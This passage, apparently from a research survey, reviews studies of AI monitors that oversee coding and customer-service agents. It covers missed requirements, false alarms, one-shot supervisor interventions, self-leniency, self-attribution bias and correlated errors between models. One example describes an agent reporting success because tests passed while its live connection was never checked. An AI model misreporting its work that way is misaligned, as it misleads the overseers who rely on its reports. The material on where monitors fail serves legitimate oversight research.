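To find out why monitors failed, the researchers traced the misses of three models using the graph. According to one judge, GLM-5.3 missed 273 of SpecGAP's 484 deleted requirements. In 29 cases it never opened the right file, and in 42 the display left out the relevant lines. In the other 202 (74%), the relevant code was in view. In FeedbackTrace, the three models each missed between 55 and 59 of the 100 decisions, and the evidence was in view for every miss.

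Better search can't fix those failures. A clearer layout might, since a line in view can still be hard to pick out among tens of thousands of words. But the monitor may also have read the line without identifying it as something a user would want to know.

A monitor can also waste people's attention with false alarms. In a separate experiment, three of the models had to detect whether a case contained anything worth disclosing, and half of the cases didn't. On real sessions, GLM-5.3 with the graph raised a warning in 54% of those that needed one and 16% of those that didn't. Without the graph, the figures were 46% and 36%. If one session in ten needed a warning, about 27% of GLM-5.3's warnings would be justified with the graph and 12% without it. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna raised a warning in 94% of the sessions that needed one but also in 84% of those that didn't, so a user would soon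 learn to ignore its warnings.

Sun and colleagues also added the graph to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, together with checklists that made the agent review its plans, changes and conclusions. They ran each of five research tasks once with these additions and once without them. In one task, the agent had to confirm that its program could reach an outside service. Four checks passed, and the ordinary agent reported success. The agent with the review traced the response, found that the program had reused a stored one without contacting the service, and reported that the live connection was still untested.

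Passing checks were a proxy for a working connection, and the review exposed the assumed link between the two. This is a good example of what such a monitor is for, but one run of each kind isn't enough to tell how often this would happen, or whether the graph or the checklists were responsible for the result.

### One chance to intervene

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether a monitor can step in before a bad decision does damage, rather than only name the decision. In the test, worker agents handle refunds, product recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. Before each action that can't be undone, such as a refund or an email, a supervising model reads the record of the run so far. The supervisor can let the action go ahead or replace it with one of its own, but it can intervene only once per run, and nobody tells it whether the run is heading for failure.

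The researchers then restore the shop to its state just before the intervention and let the same worker continue five times from the supervisor's action. As a control, they also let it continue five times from its own original action. The effect of the intervention is

success rate after the supervisor's action − success rate after the worker's own action

Without the control, the supervisor would get credit for runs in which the worker would have recovered anyway. In a related test, models saw a complete failed run and chose one action to replace. In one run, most of the models rewrote an email. With most of those rewrites, the worker then succeeded five times out of five, compared with one in five after its own email. A wrong correction can also do harm. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and the worker then failed every time, although it had succeeded in three of five continuations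 from its own refund.

The live test used 62 runs that had failed and 25 that had succeeded. Effects are in percentage points.

| Supervisor | Interventions in failing runs | Effect on failing runs | Interventions in succeeding runs | Effect on succeeding runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +0.8 |
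| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | 0.0 |

The supervisors did no measurable harm to runs that would have succeeded; the +0.8 is one extra success in 125 continuations. But the researchers had kept only successful runs that still succeeded in at least 80% of replays, so an intervention was unlikely to make them fail. Most of the unnecessary interventions only replaced a refund or an email with the supervisor's version, and the worker then finished the task. An unnecessary intervention in a more fragile run could do more harm.

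The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run, yet even the best one raised the success rate by less than half. Choosing the right action at the right moment seems to have been harder than detecting problems.

GPT-6.1 Sol shows most clearly the gap between correcting known failures and supervising live. When it saw a complete run and knew the run had failed, its corrections raised success by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. In 81% of its live interventions in failing runs, it made the worker read something, often early, and the worker could still make the same mistake later. A company that chooses a monitor based on how well it explains past failures might therefore choose the wrong one.

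Some of the shop's traps are assumed links. For instance, the printed batch number on relabelled boxes is out of date, so a worker that uses it to decide whether a recall applies is relying on a false proxy. But the worker can scan the QR code, the only source of the correct batch, and a program checks the final refunds and stock exactly. The support company's log contains nothing that a supervisor could check in the same way.

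### Whether a monitor can notice an assumption it shares

If the monitor also assumes that satisfied customers stay silent, it may read the closing message, see the ticket close and find nothing to report. No study cited here tests that assumption directly, but several measure how often models make or overlook the same mistakes.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models review code written by all ten, without telling them which model wrote it. Each wrong implementation was paired with a correct one that the same model wrote for the same request, and the reviewers could write and run tests. On average, they judged 53% of the code correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5.5, the best at telling correct code from wrong code, still accepted 77% of the wrong code. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of the wrong code, but rejected 58% of the correct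 code.

The three GPT reviewers were far more lenient with their own work:

| | Own code | Other models' code |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong implementations accepted | 68% to 82% | 37% to 52% |
| Correct implementations rejected | 14% to 34% | 45% to 61% |

This may be a shared blind spot, where the reviewer reads the requirement the way the author did, or the reviewer may simply prefer a familiar style. Either explanation fits the second row, where the models approved more of their own code whether it was right or wrong, and so were only slightly worse at telling the two apart.

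How a company presents the work to the monitor also matters. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that monitors reported risky or incorrect actions less often when an action appeared as the monitor's own earlier turn in the conversation. Telling the monitor that the same model had produced the action didn't have this effect. A company can easily avoid the problem by showing the monitor the action in a fresh conversation, as part of a user's message. This bias can't explain the GPT reviewers' leniency, because they started in fresh conversations and didn't know whose code they were reading.

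Using a monitor from another developer may reduce the errors it shares with the agent, but probably won't eliminate them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models are more likely to make the same errors if they come from the same developer or if they are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

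Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why changing developers may help less than one would hope. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two monitors each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, the share that both accept would be 4%. When researchers read models' judgements from their internal activations, the typical error correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. At a correlation of 0.36, the share that both accept would be 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce that share only to 8.2%, while halving both error rates and keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 4.2%.

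Measurements on 15 open-weight models fit this. Pairs of models from the same family shared 9.8% of false claims under one method of reading the activations, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. Under another method, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. These were simple factual claims, and nobody has measured how often models share a belief about what customers do.

Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without knowing the truth, by asking two models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, because the statements can't both be true. But if the agent and the monitor both accept that a closed ticket means a solved problem, and both reject the opposite, their answers are consistent, so the check detects no error even if the claim is false.

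A monitor can also pick up an assumption from the work it is checking. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) studied models that wrote a precise specification while seeing both the requirement and faulty code. Most of the specifications that failed did not approve the faulty code. When one did, the model had more often followed the code's mistake than written a specification that was too weak. Showing the requirements clearly may counteract this. In Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, giving the model that wrote the tests a checklist of rules from the specification led to correct code 38 percentage points more often. A company could have the monitor write down what it will check before it sees the agent's work.

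Checking the agent's behaviour against the requirement wouldn't help if the requirement itself contained the assumption. If the support company's document defines a solved ticket as one that stays closed for 14 days, the agent's behaviour matches it. The monitor can still help without questioning the definition. It can point out that the agent tells customers that reopened tickets go to the back of the queue, though nobody asked for this, and ask the manager to confirm whether she wants it. A manager who has talked to customers might see the problem at once.

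Otherwise, the correction has to come from outside the agent. Cuadron and Gupta also had agents build software through chains of 20 requests, each starting from the code the previous one left. Unaided, the agents completed 51% of the chains on average. When they were told after each failed request only that verification had failed, and were given one attempt at a repair, they completed 59%, but they also broke working features in more of the chains. The verification used hidden tests, which the agents' own beliefs couldn't affect.

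The weekly phone calls could help the support company's monitor in the same way. If the record showed "ticket closed" next to "customer says the problem is not fixed", even a monitor that made the same assumption as the agent could report the contradiction.
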